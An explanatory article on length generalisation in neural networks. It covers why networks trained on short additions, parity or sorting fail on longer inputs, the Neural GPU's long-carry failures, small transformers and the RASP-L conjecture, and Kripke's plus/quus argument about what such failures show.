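# Length generalisation on algorithmic tasks: what failures on longer inputs reveal about learned algorithms and the reliability of deployed models

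## What length generalisation is and the argument built on it

Length generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to perform correctly on inputs, or required sequences of steps, longer than any in its training data. Researchers mostly study it on algorithmic tasks, where an exact procedure gives the right answer for inputs of any size, such as adding two numbers, sorting a list, or deciding whether a string of bits holds an odd number of ones (the parity task). *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives the typical example of training a network on 10-digit addition and testing it on 20-digit problems. Networks that add almost perfectly at the training lengths often fail on numbers a few digits longer. Many researchers take such failures as a sign that the network learned something other than addition, and some also see them as a warning about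 models in everyday use.

### Networks, tokens and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimisation procedure runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. The examples come from a training distribution, which is a particular way of drawing inputs, such as choosing pairs of numbers with one to ten digits, each length equally likely. New examples drawn the same way are in-distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions, and testing on longer inputs is one kind. Two networks with the same design and data can still end up with different weights, because a random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

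The networks in the cases below mostly work on sequences of tokens, which may be digits, words or fragments of words. A recurrent network reads the tokens one at a time and keeps a fixed-size list of numbers called its state. It computes a new state from each token and the old state, using the same weights at every step.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes the tokens of its input in parallel through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention lets every token collect information from others. The network computes a score $s_j$ for each available token $j$, turns the scores into proportions, and averages the tokens' information in those proportions. The softmax function does the turning:

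$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The proportions are all positive and add up to one. Every extra token adds a term to the denominator, which reduces the other tokens' shares. If the one relevant token scores 5 and all the rest score 0, it receives 94% of the attention among 10 tokens and 13% among 1,000. A transformer usually also receives a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the sequence, so a longer input can also contain positions that never occurred in training.

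Language models produce text one token at a time and feed each token back in before computing the next. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps per token. Chain of thought eases that limit by having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, which lets it carry out more sequential steps than its layers allow for a single token.

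A transformer may still succeed on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues point out that, positional encodings aside, one fixed setting of a transformer's weights defines a function on sequences of any length. In their simplest example, counting from *a* to *b*, the model finds the start marker, reads *a* and *b*, and repeatedly outputs the latest number plus one until it reaches *b*. Weights that carry out these steps on short sequences can also carry them out on long ones. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) defines a learning method as achieving length generalisation if, for any error tolerance and confidence level, some training length and number of examples are enough to keep error within that tolerance, with that confidence, on problems of arbitrarily large size. Experiments can only test a sample of these problems, up to the longest length tried.

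### Why addition makes a clean test

Schoolbook addition starts from the last digit and works leftwards, column by column. In column $i$ one adds the two digits $a_i$ and $b_i$ and the carry $c_i$ from the column before, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries the rest:

$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i + b_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Each column in an addition problem has two digits with ten possible values each and a carry with two, which makes 200 possible column problems. Short sums can include all of them. A 20-digit sum has more columns than a 10-digit sum but no new kind of column, so the same rule applies. An experimenter can therefore change only the length of the input and calculate the correct answer. Few tests of language or reasoning allow this, because changing the topic or wording usually alters several things at once,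 and people may disagree about the right answer.

The test is imperfect, though. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides decimal addition into finding the two digits that belong together and adding them with the carry, and attributes most of the difficulty to the first step. A network could correctly add all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, yet still get a long sum wrong because it pairs the wrong digits.

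### Plus and quus

How much can short sums show about which rule a network follows? The standard philosophical treatment comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" this person always meant a different function, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives its definition:

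$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus, and fits equally well infinitely many other functions that differ from addition somewhere past 57. Kripke asks what fact about the person makes it true that she meant plus. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models, with the training data in place of the person's finite history of use.

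The question is slightly different for a trained network, which has definite weights and can be given 68 + 57 to see what it outputs. The point about evidence still applies. If a network has trained on sums of up to *n* digits and gets them all right, its answers are consistent with addition, but also with every function that matches addition up to *n* digits and differs afterwards. Testing on longer sums rules out some of these functions, but not those that differ from addition only beyond the new length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts how Kripke similarly redefined the deviant function so that it agrees with addition on all numbers small enough for the person to have any disposition to add them.

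One reply is that a network has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some of the functions that fit its training data over others, which comes from its architecture and training procedure. The definition of quus has an extra clause, so a network biased towards simple functions should learn plus instead. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues propose a more specific bias, conjecturing that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. RASP-L is a small programming language in which each line compiles into at most one transformer layer. If the shortest program is correct at every length, the transformer should be too.

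*Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) shows how a well-chosen preference can determine a function's output on longer lists from a short example. A function that turns [2, 3] into [3, 2] might be reversal, or it might be a quus-like function that reverses pairs and leaves triples alone. The paper requires that renaming elements before applying the function give the same result as renaming them afterwards, and that the same hold for deleting elements. When the function is applied to [2, 4, 3], deleting the 4 from the output must then leave [3, 2], deleting the 2 must leave [3, 4], and deleting the 3 must leave [4, 2]. Only [3, 4, 2] satisfies all of these, so the single example of length two determines the output, and the same reasoning applies to every longer list. Lewis and colleagues grant that a sceptic could question the two requirements too.

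A bias can also favour the wrong function. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) considers the task of recognising strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training set holds just two such strings, a list of the two may be shorter than a rule that counts, and in that case a learner biased towards short rules will pick the list. The list is a shortcut, meaning a procedure that gives the right answers on the training inputs but not in general. Inductive bias narrows the choice of function, but whether it leads to the intended algorithm depends on the architecture, the task and the data, and has to be checked case by case.

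Another reply comes from the theory of learning in the limit, which began with work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains it with a puzzle about green emeralds that has the same structure as Kripke's. To apply it to addition, suppose that the true function is either plus or a quus with an unknown threshold, and that examples arrive in order of size. One learner guesses plus until an example contradicts it, then switches to the quus with that threshold. It ends up with the right function whichever one is true. A second learner always guesses a quus whose threshold lies just above the largest number so far, so if the function is plus, it never guesses correctly. This gives a reason to guess plus that does not depend on plus being simpler or more natural. But if the function is plus, the first learner never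 finds out that its guess is right.

For neural networks, this reply requires training examples that keep getting longer, whereas a real training run stops at some length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes formal guarantees of this kind, in which a series of transformers trained on ever longer inputs converges on one algorithm. Such theorems, including those in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), assume an idealised learner. Barman and colleagues reject the reply altogether because it presupposes that terms keep a constant meaning as the domain grows, which Kripke's sceptic disputes. Their objection is fair as a response to Kripke's problem, but it has less force when an engineer wants to know whether a network computes sums, because in that case arithmetic defines the correct answer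 at every length.

### The argument in three steps

The usual reading of failures on longer inputs can be set out like this:

1. The underdetermination step: success at the training lengths does not settle which algorithm the network learned.
2. The diagnosis step: failure on longer inputs shows that the learned algorithm differs from the intended one.
3. The prediction step: such a difference predicts unreliable behaviour in deployment.

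The first step applies the plus/quus point to networks. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) states that "low training loss does not certify algorithmic correctness", where loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Zhou, Alon and colleagues ask whether transformers "genuinely grasp the correct underlying algorithms" or rely on memorisation and shortcuts.

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) states the diagnosis step most bluntly. It holds that, for a rule without exceptions, "any accuracy below 100% proves that the model has not learned the rule". Wei adds that a child who understands addition does not occasionally get 5 for 2 + 2. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reasons in the same way about a network meant to learn made-up rules from a few examples. The network could not even copy a string when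 the rule's length fell outside the training range of 2 to 8, and the paper concludes that the network "isn't a systematic learner".

The prediction step is intuitively appealing because if long inputs expose a network's reliance on a shortcut, other unfamiliar inputs may expose it too. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make a similar point when they warn that high benchmark accuracy need not mean robust reasoning. They gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. GPT-4.1's accuracy was at least 94% with up to 128 names but fell to 77.5% with 1,024. When given two equivalent wordings at that length, it answered both correctly in only 56.8% of the usable pairs.

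Applying such results to deployed models also assumes that the models will receive inputs on which the learned and intended algorithms disagree. A shop till that computed quus with a threshold of a trillion would never give a customer the wrong total. A deployed assistant may also use a calculator for its sums.

The converse claim is that success on longer inputs shows that the network learned the algorithm. One can accept either this claim or the diagnosis step while doubting the other. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues come close to the converse claim when they write that the length test "gives an indication of whether the model has learned the correct underlying algorithm". *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports that a network trained on lists of 16 numbers sorted lists of 64 and 128 without error, and infers that the execution rule it learned carries over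 to much longer runs.

Strictly, the same objection applies to the converse, since a later threshold is always possible. Success at longer lengths is still better evidence than this objection suggests. A function that agrees with sorting from length 16 to 128 and then departs from it would need some reason to depart there, and usually nobody can think of one. The more practical worry is that a different procedure may also give right answers at every tested length. In Jiang and Zhai's task, a model can skip the chain of comparisons because the person at the very front never appears behind anyone, so one statement about that person is enough to reveal the answer. Success on a thousand names would then show little about whether the model can link a thousand comparisons.

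### Competence and performance

The main objection to the diagnosis step is that someone who knows schoolbook addition perfectly well will still forget a carry or misread a column on a long enough sum. If she has an independent 1% chance of error in each column, she gets about 90% of 10-digit sums right and about 37% of 100-digit sums. By Wei's criterion she has not learned to add, but hardly anyone would say that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even Kripke's sceptic does not treat a forgotten carry as a reason to doubt that she means addition by "plus".

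In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. Competence is the underlying knowledge of a rule, and performance is what a person does with it on a given occasion, with limited memory and attention. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the psychologist Chaz Firestone's definition of competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". If the distinction applies to models, a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the rule. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), failure supports the conclusion that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. For networks, the other explanations include diluted attention, unfamiliar positions and limited numerical precision. For reasons like these, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues expect a transformer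 to do somewhat worse on longer inputs even when it has learned something close to the right program.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the distinction largely does not make sense for language models. Its reason is that people stumble over sentences nested inside sentences because they run out of working memory, whereas nothing suggests that more time or memory would change how a language model handles them. Jiang and Zhai's results make this harder to maintain for models that write out their reasoning. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 77.1% of the ordering questions right, pooled over 4 to 1,024 names; at the highest reasoning setting it got 99.9%. The extra room to work helped much as paper and pencil help a person. The same setting did less well on a separate set of 2,048-name questions, scoring 94% on one wording and 65% on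 the equivalent one.

Barman and colleagues propose using the way accuracy falls on longer inputs to distinguish a model that makes slips in applying a rule from one that never learned it. Slips should lower accuracy gradually as the input grows, while a network that never learned the rule should fail sharply just past the training lengths. They wrote a column-by-column addition rule into the prompt and asked models to apply it. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum in 90% of 5-digit problems and 39% of 35-digit problems. A constant chance of a slip in each column, set to match the first figure, would predict 48% for the second, so slips explain most of the decline. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct went from 82% to zero, where the same calculation predicts 25%. A constant slip rate alone can't explain that drop, but we can't tell from the accuracy curve whether the model lacked the rule or couldn't keep its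 place in a long number. Correct answers don't prove that Qwen followed the rule either, since only 24 of its 90 correct 5-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps.

Behaviour alone may never settle whether a wrong answer is a slip or the correct output of a different rule, for a reason that also comes from Kripke. A person might reliably answer 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6. If her rule is whatever fits her answers, she never makes a mistake, however odd the rule. The same is true of a network that always outputs its most probable token, because it computes one fixed function that includes its wrong answers. To call some of those answers slips, a researcher needs other evidence, such as the network's internal workings, the steps it writes down, or what happens when a suspected obstacle is removed. The cases that follow each test one or more of the argument's three steps, and they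 differ considerably in how much of this evidence they can offer.

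## Binary arithmetic in the Neural GPU

The Neural GPU is a network design that learned to add and multiply binary numbers from examples. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained it on numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors when they tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. A year later, Sutskever and two other researchers showed that Neural GPUs fail on some very simple sums and products. This is evidence against the claim that success on longer inputs shows a network has learned the algorithm.

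### How the network can multiply

The Neural GPU writes its input into a grid with one row per symbol and four cells per row. Each cell holds 24 numbers. A small layer then recomputes every cell from the three-by-three block of cells around it, using the same weights everywhere in the grid (a convolutional layer). If $s$ is the state of the grid, the layer computes

$$s' = u \odot s + (1-u) \odot \tanh\big(U * (r \odot s) + B\big)$$

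where $U$ and $B$ are learned weights, $*$ is the convolution and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The layer computes $u$ and $r$ from the same neighbourhoods and keeps them between 0 and 1. Where $u$ is close to 1 a cell keeps its old value, and where it is close to 0 the cell takes a new one.

The network applies two such layers in turn, repeats the pair as many times as the input has symbols, and reads the answer from the first cell of each row. Two $d$-bit numbers and the sign between them make $2d+1$ symbols, so longer numbers use a bigger grid and more repetitions but the same weights.

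Schoolbook multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes $n^2$ single-digit products. An ordinary recurrent network does a fixed amount of work per token, so its total work grows only in proportion to $n$. The Neural GPU's work grows as $n^2$, because both the number of cells it updates at each step and the number of steps are proportional to $n$. Kaiser and Sutskever also compare it to a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells repeatedly update by one fixed rule that depends only on neighbouring cells. Atrubin's algorithm, one such rule, multiplies two $n$-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to $n$. The comparison is loose, because an automaton's cells have discrete states and the Neural GPU's hold continuous values. The comparison makes it plausible that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them.

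### Error-free at 2,000 bits

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on 10,000 random examples of each length, moving on to longer numbers once it got over 90% of examples right at the current length. In testing, they counted an answer as correct only if every bit was correct. The Neural GPU scored 100% at 2,000 bits on both tasks. A recurrent network with an added stack for memory, trained on the same lengths, got 88% of 100-bit additions right and none of the 200-bit ones. A recurrent network with attention got every 100-bit addition wrong.

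These are the best results from 729 training runs with different random seeds and settings. Many runs produced networks that worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few reached 2,000 bits without error.

### Carries that travel far

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained larger Neural GPUs and extended them to decimal arithmetic. Their addition models correctly answered more than 99% of random sums much longer than those in training, with one wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure. The same models failed when a carry had to travel through many columns.

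A short sum shows what such a carry involves. In binary, 127 + 1 looks like this, with columns numbered from the right:

| Column | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 127 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer (128) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Column 1 contains two ones, so its result is 0 and it produces a carry. Columns 2 to 7 each contain a single one, which the incoming carry raises to two, so each also gives 0 and passes the carry on. Column 8 contains two zeros, so the carry becomes a 1 there, seven places from where it began. An adder that dropped every carry after four places would get columns 1 to 5 right but leave ones in columns 6 and 7, giving 01100000, which is 96.

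Price and colleagues' binary models typically failed once a carry had to travel more than about 20 places. Extending the pattern above from seven ones to thirty gives 1,073,741,823 + 1, which involves no carry in decimal. Adding long carries to the training data did not solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, which limited carries to 20 places, and the resulting models usually handled carries of 20 places but not 30.

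Some of the explanations from the previous section don't apply here. A 30-place carry fits into a 31-bit sum, which is much shorter than the random sums the models got right, so unfamiliar positions don't cause the failure. The network also doesn't run out of steps, because it repeats its layers more times than the sum has columns.

### How often random sums contain a long carry

In a random binary sum, a column contains two ones with probability 1/4 and exactly one 1 with probability 1/2. Suppose that a column receives a carry that started exactly $j$ places to its right. The starting column must contain two ones, and each of the $j-1$ columns in between must contain exactly one, which has probability $\frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{j-1} = \frac{1}{2^{j+1}}$. Adding this up for all distances of at least $k$ gives

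$$\sum_{j \ge k} \frac{1}{2^{j+1}} = \frac{1}{2^k}$$

which is the figure that Price and colleagues use. For $k = 20$ it is one in 1,048,576, and they conclude that random examples will not reveal a failure to carry further than about 20 places.

One in a million is the chance for a single column, however, and a long sum has many columns. Izsak and Pippenger (2008), in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, give the odds for a whole sum, following Donald Knuth. An $n$-bit random sum contains a carry that travels at least $k$ places with a probability of about

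$$1 - e^{-n/2^{k+1}}$$

With 2,000 bits and 20 places, this is about one in a thousand. An adder whose only fault was dropping every carry after 20 places would get about one in 2,100 random 2,000-bit sums wrong. It would score above 99.9%, and a test of 1,000 such sums would more often than not find no error. Rare inputs of this kind become more common as length grows, which also matters for sorting.

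By the same theory, the longest carry in a random $n$-bit sum travels about $\log_2 n - 0.67$ places on average, or roughly ten places at 2,000 bits. In 10,000 uniformly random sums at each length up to 20 bits, the longest carry should travel about 16 places. A typical test sum was therefore a hundred times longer than the longest training sums but needed no carry longer than those already in the training data, so the 2,000-bit test barely tested generalisation to longer carries.

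Computer designers have long known about this gap between average and worst cases. *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*, by Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues, traces it to a 1946 report by Arthur Burks, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann. It also analyses an adder that handles all columns at once, in repeated rounds. The adder needs about $\log_2 n$ rounds on average but $n$ in the worst case. Because it stops only when no carry remains, it is fast on typical inputs and correct on all of them.

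### One design, many learned adders

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition model with 1,121 different random seeds and measured how far a carry could travel before each model failed at least half the time. The limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the models. Almost all the others, 5.5% of the total, reached at least 33 digits, and the best one reached 112. Extrapolating from the successful models, they estimate that it would take about 200 million attempts to find one that could carry through 1,000 digits.

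A random test would barely distinguish these models. A decimal column passes on a carry only if its two digits add up to nine, which happens one time in ten. Only about one random 100-digit sum in 24,000 contains a carry that travels seven places or more, so a model that fails at seven places and a model that works up to 112 could get almost the same score. The models had the same design and task and differed only in their seed, which makes this direct evidence for the underdetermination step. Almost no models had limits between 9 and 33, which also suggests that training produced two kinds of solution rather than one kind with varying amounts of noise.

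Multiplication also failed on numbers with many leading zeros. One decimal model correctly answered 4 to 2 × 2, but when 99 zeros preceded each 2, it wrote a string of spurious digits in the middle of the answer. It still got 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right with the same padding. In a test of all 100 pairs of single digits with leading zeros, one randomly chosen model failed on 38. A uniformly random 100-digit number starts with 99 zeros with probability $10^{-99}$, so random testing would almost never find these failures.

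The pairs that failed varied from seed to seed, and Price and colleagues note that averaging several models would remove these errors. Averaging would not fix the failures on long carries, which all the models shared, but it can still raise the score on random tests. Kaiser and Sutskever had found that groups of five averaged models almost always worked perfectly on long random binary inputs.

### What a passed length test leaves open

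The converse claim fails here in practice as well as in principle. An adder that stops propagating carries after 20 places is a natural thing for a network to learn from 20-bit sums, and it passes most random tests at a hundred times that length.

Price and colleagues conclude that their models did not learn the "true algorithm" as well as they had hoped. The errors could also be slips by models that did learn to pass carries along, but whose carry signal fades on the way. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

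Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained networks that, like the Neural GPU, add by repeatedly applying one local rule to a grid. In these networks the carry moves as a visible wave, taking about 3.5 steps per bit. When they switched off one particular channel (one of the numbers stored in every cell) in an 8-bit model, 90% of sums without a carry stayed correct, but only 18% of those in which a carry travelled through three or more bits. So the model has a working carry mechanism, but these networks are not always exact adders. Every model scored 100% on random tests, yet when Zhechev and Walas retrained two 8-bit models and tried all 65,536 pairs of inputs, they found seven errors in one and six in the other. Most of the models they ran for longer than in training also lost most of their correct answers. A network can therefore contain a recognisable part of the intended algorithm and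 still not compute the right function.

Testing every input is practical only for small sizes, since there are about a trillion pairs of 20-bit numbers. For longer inputs, results depend heavily on how researchers count errors and choose test cases. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) improved the design so that two of five models got over 99% of the bits right when multiplying 2,000-bit numbers. But a 4,000-bit product with 99% of its bits right can have 40 wrong bits, and the best model made at least one error in 19 of 1,024 products. Most of the models also got a few short products wrong, sometimes ones from the training set. Freivalds and Liepins say that a truly inferred algorithm would make no errors at any length, and that their models don't achieve this.

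Later researchers added structured inputs to the length test. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) require a network to be right on random numbers and also on every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 777 + 444, because they found these to be the hard cases. The follow-up paper, *Differentiable Exact Learning*, reports that the Neural GPU works up to 2,000 bits on random inputs, but up to at most 20 bits for addition and 8 for multiplication on structured ones. In a sum of two repeated digits, all columns are alike, so either every column starts its own carry or none does, and no carry has to travel far. A test set of random and repeated-digit sums could therefore miss the failure on long carries that motivated it.

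For this reason, *Differentiable Exact Learning* goes beyond testing. Its networks learn from step-by-step records of schoolbook arithmetic, which contain much more information than the questions and answers the Neural GPU received. The researchers then extract a small, explicit set of rules from each trained network and prove those rules correct for numbers of every length. The proofs apply to the networks themselves only under further assumptions, which the paper supports with experiments. The paper also proves that no general method can take any two procedures of this kind and compute a test length at which agreement would guarantee agreement on all inputs.

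### When someone chooses the input

Whether a rare error matters in use depends on the source of the inputs. The failure rate of one in 2,100 applies to uniformly random numbers, but real data are seldom uniformly random. Computer records often pad numbers with leading zeros, and a counter that reaches 999,999 carries through six digits at the next step. An attacker who knows the weakness can also deliberately construct a sum that fails.

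A rare carry error has already proved exploitable in ordinary software. In 2017 engineers found a misplaced carry in the cryptography code of the programming language Go, which made about one subtraction in a billion come out wrong. In *crypto/elliptic*, the bug's entry in Go's public bug list, the programmer agl (2017) judged it "not obviously exploitable" but allowed that someone might find a way. Later that year, *Squeezing a key through a carry bit*, a lecture at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), showed that an attacker who chose the inputs could use the bug to recover a complete secret key from some systems. Finding inputs that triggered the bug took a lot of computation, whereas adding one to a row of thirty ones is enough to trigger an error in a Neural GPU with a 20-place limit.

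## Parity and addition in small transformers

The Neural GPU made its mistakes on rare inputs, but a small transformer trained on ordinary addition usually fails on random sums only a few digits longer than those in training. Yet similar transformers can count, copy or sort well beyond their training lengths. Researchers have traced the difference to the task, the notation, and how the transformer encodes position.

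### Two ways to compute parity

One way to solve the parity task is to read the string of bits from left to right and keep a running tally $p_i$, which is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Starting from $p_0 = 0$, each new bit $b_i$ updates it:

$$p_i = (p_{i-1} + b_i) \bmod 2$$

For the string 0 1 1 0 1, the tally runs 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the final 1 means the number of ones is odd. Each step combines one of two tally values with one of two bits, which gives four cases. Very short strings contain all four, so longer strings only need more steps of the same kind.

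Another method counts all the ones at once and then looks up whether the count is odd. This is a shortcut because a network trained on strings with up to 20 ones can learn the right answer for every count from 0 to 20 but learns nothing about 21.

Transformers are well suited to counting because attention averages information over many tokens, so one layer can easily compute the fraction of ones in a string. To get parity from that fraction, the network needs a function that flips between "even" and "odd" every time the fraction rises by $1/n$. Going from 20 bits to 40 doubles the number of flips from 20 to 40 and halves the spacing between them. Keeping a running tally avoids this problem but takes $n$ sequential steps, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

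Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, further trained (fine-tuned) four of Google's LaMDA language models on parity. The models had between 244 million and 64 billion weights. All four learned parity on strings of up to about 20 bits, but accuracy fell quickly on longer strings, and model size made little difference.

Longer strings contain more tokens as well as more ones, so this test doesn't show which causes the failure. Anil and colleagues therefore fixed the length at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, training on 10 to 20 and testing on 1 to 30. The model scored 100% on the trained counts but averaged no better than chance on the others. It tended to give one answer for strings with clearly more ones and the other for strings with clearly more zeros, so its accuracy on these strings alternated between nearly 100% and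 nearly 0% from one count to the next.

This is good evidence for the diagnosis step. Every string had 30 tokens, so no positions were new to the model. Slips are also an unlikely explanation, because the untrained counts included 1 to 9, where a running tally changes less often than in training. Anil and colleagues conclude that the model counts the ones and applies thresholds to the result. They infer this from its answers and did not examine the network's internals.

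They found a similar pattern in a task about short computer programs, in which each line sets a variable to true or false, often by referring to earlier variables. A model trained on programs of up to 16 lines handled longer ones well if the longest chain of variables that depended on one another was no longer than in training. The number of sequential steps mattered more than the number of lines.

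### Writing the tally down

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models to write out the running parity on a scratchpad, which should remove this obstacle because each token then needs only one step. For the string 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, the model would write 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0. The models still failed on longer strings. Padding the examples so that the relevant bit was always at the same distance helped but did not solve the problem. On strings longer than any in training, the models even made mistakes in the first few steps, which they had performed correctly on shorter strings. Anil and colleagues infer that attention was picking out the wrong bits. If so, the models may have learned the update rule but failed to find the next bit to apply it to.

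A larger LaMDA model did better without any fine-tuning. The prompt presented parity as a series of coin flips and included a few short worked examples. The model followed the same pattern for up to 20 flips, with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers also fine-tuned the model on such prompts, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the scratchpad, as one would expect from slips. In models fine-tuned without worked examples, the error rate per step jumped as soon as the input exceeded the training lengths. The prompts numbered every flip, which may have helped the model find the next one.

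Recurrent networks suit parity better because their state can hold the running tally. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to test which designs generalise to longer inputs on each task. They ordered the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies problems by the kind of memory they require. Parity is at the lowest level, which requires only a fixed number of states. Reversing a string needs a stack, and they place binary addition higher still, among tasks that need a tape to write on.

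Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise to longer inputs on any task above the lowest level. LSTMs, recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory, also generalised on tasks that need a counter, but only networks with a built-in stack or tape did so on the higher levels. For some designs, even large amounts of extra data made no difference. Delétang and colleagues scored each design by the best of ten random seeds to test whether it could learn the right algorithm at all. Their transformers had no scratchpad, and the hierarchy also describes transformers poorly, since they usually fail at parity, one of its simplest tasks.

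### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues replaced the hierarchy with a measure of difficulty designed for transformers. Their RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer that has mastered its training examples is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

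RASP-L programs act on a whole sequence at once. They can transform each token separately, or give each token information from earlier tokens that meet some condition, as an attention layer does. They have no loops, because a transformer can't repeat its layers. They can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but they can't do any other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues expect a positional encoding that supports such arithmetic on 20 tokens to stop working on 50.

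Copying a list shows how much the restriction on positions matters. Suppose the list is *a c d b*, with no repeats, and the network has just written *c*. It can find the *c* in the original list and write the next item, *d*. Attention can do this with a mechanism called an induction head, and the rule works for lists of any length. If the list contains only *a*s and *b*s, the last letter written matches many places, so the network has to work out how far along it is. Networks trained on lists of up to 40 distinct tokens copied lists of 50 perfectly, while those trained on two-letter lists did not generalise to longer ones. The researchers also found no short program for parity or addition, and networks trained on these tasks did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

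The conjecture fits these results, but the fit depends partly on the researchers' judgement. They counted a task as hard if they could not write a short program for it, which doesn't prove that none exists. They also acknowledge that finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so they can't say in advance how varied the training data must be. Later researchers made the idea more rigorous by using a related language, C-RASP, for which they could prove guarantees. A better test of the conjecture is whether it predicts the effect of changing only a task's notation.

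### Reversed digits and index hints

In ordinary notation the answer to a sum begins with its leading digit, which may depend on a carry from the other end. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the carry starts in the ones column and passes through every other. A transformer that writes from left to right has to settle all of this before it writes its first digit. If it writes the ones digit first, it needs only the carry from the column before, and it can work that out from what is already on the page. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the two digits in a column and $s_i$ for the answer digit below them, the rule is

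$$c_{i+1} = 1 \iff a_i + b_i > s_i$$

If the digits are 7 and 8, the answer digit is 5 or 6. Both are less than the sum, 15, so there is a carry. If the digits are 3 and 4, the answer digit is 7 or 8. Neither is less than the sum, 7, so there is no carry. A model can therefore use the finished part of the answer as a scratchpad for working out carries.

The network also has to find the right two digits to add. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues put a letter, which they call an index hint, in front of each digit to mark its column. With hints and a reversed answer, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 = b1a9. To add the tens, the network finds the letter *a* in both numbers. This requires matching tokens, as in copying a list without repeats, but no arithmetic on positions.

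They trained 20 networks at each of several maximum lengths and tested them on 50-digit sums. With index hints, networks generalised to longer random sums whether they wrote the answer's digits in ordinary or reversed order. On sums with the longest possible carry, most of the reversed-order networks scored perfectly once the maximum training length exceeded 40 digits, but none of the ordinary-order networks generalised. Testing only on random sums would have missed this difference, as it missed the Neural GPU's trouble with long carries. When the researchers trained on sums with a balanced mix of carry lengths, ordinary-order networks also generalised to the sums with the longest carries, as the conjecture's condition on varied data would suggest.

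Index hints had a similar effect on parity. The network received a string such as a0b0c1d1e0 and wrote +c−d+, where + means even and − means odd, updating the parity only at the ones. All networks trained on up to 40 bits were perfect at 50 bits. The extra writing alone can't explain this, because a scratchpad for a different task, finding the most common letter in a string, lowered accuracy even though it looked natural to people. The conjecture also predicted this drop, since that scratchpad required a longer program than the task itself.

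### Programs extracted from trained networks

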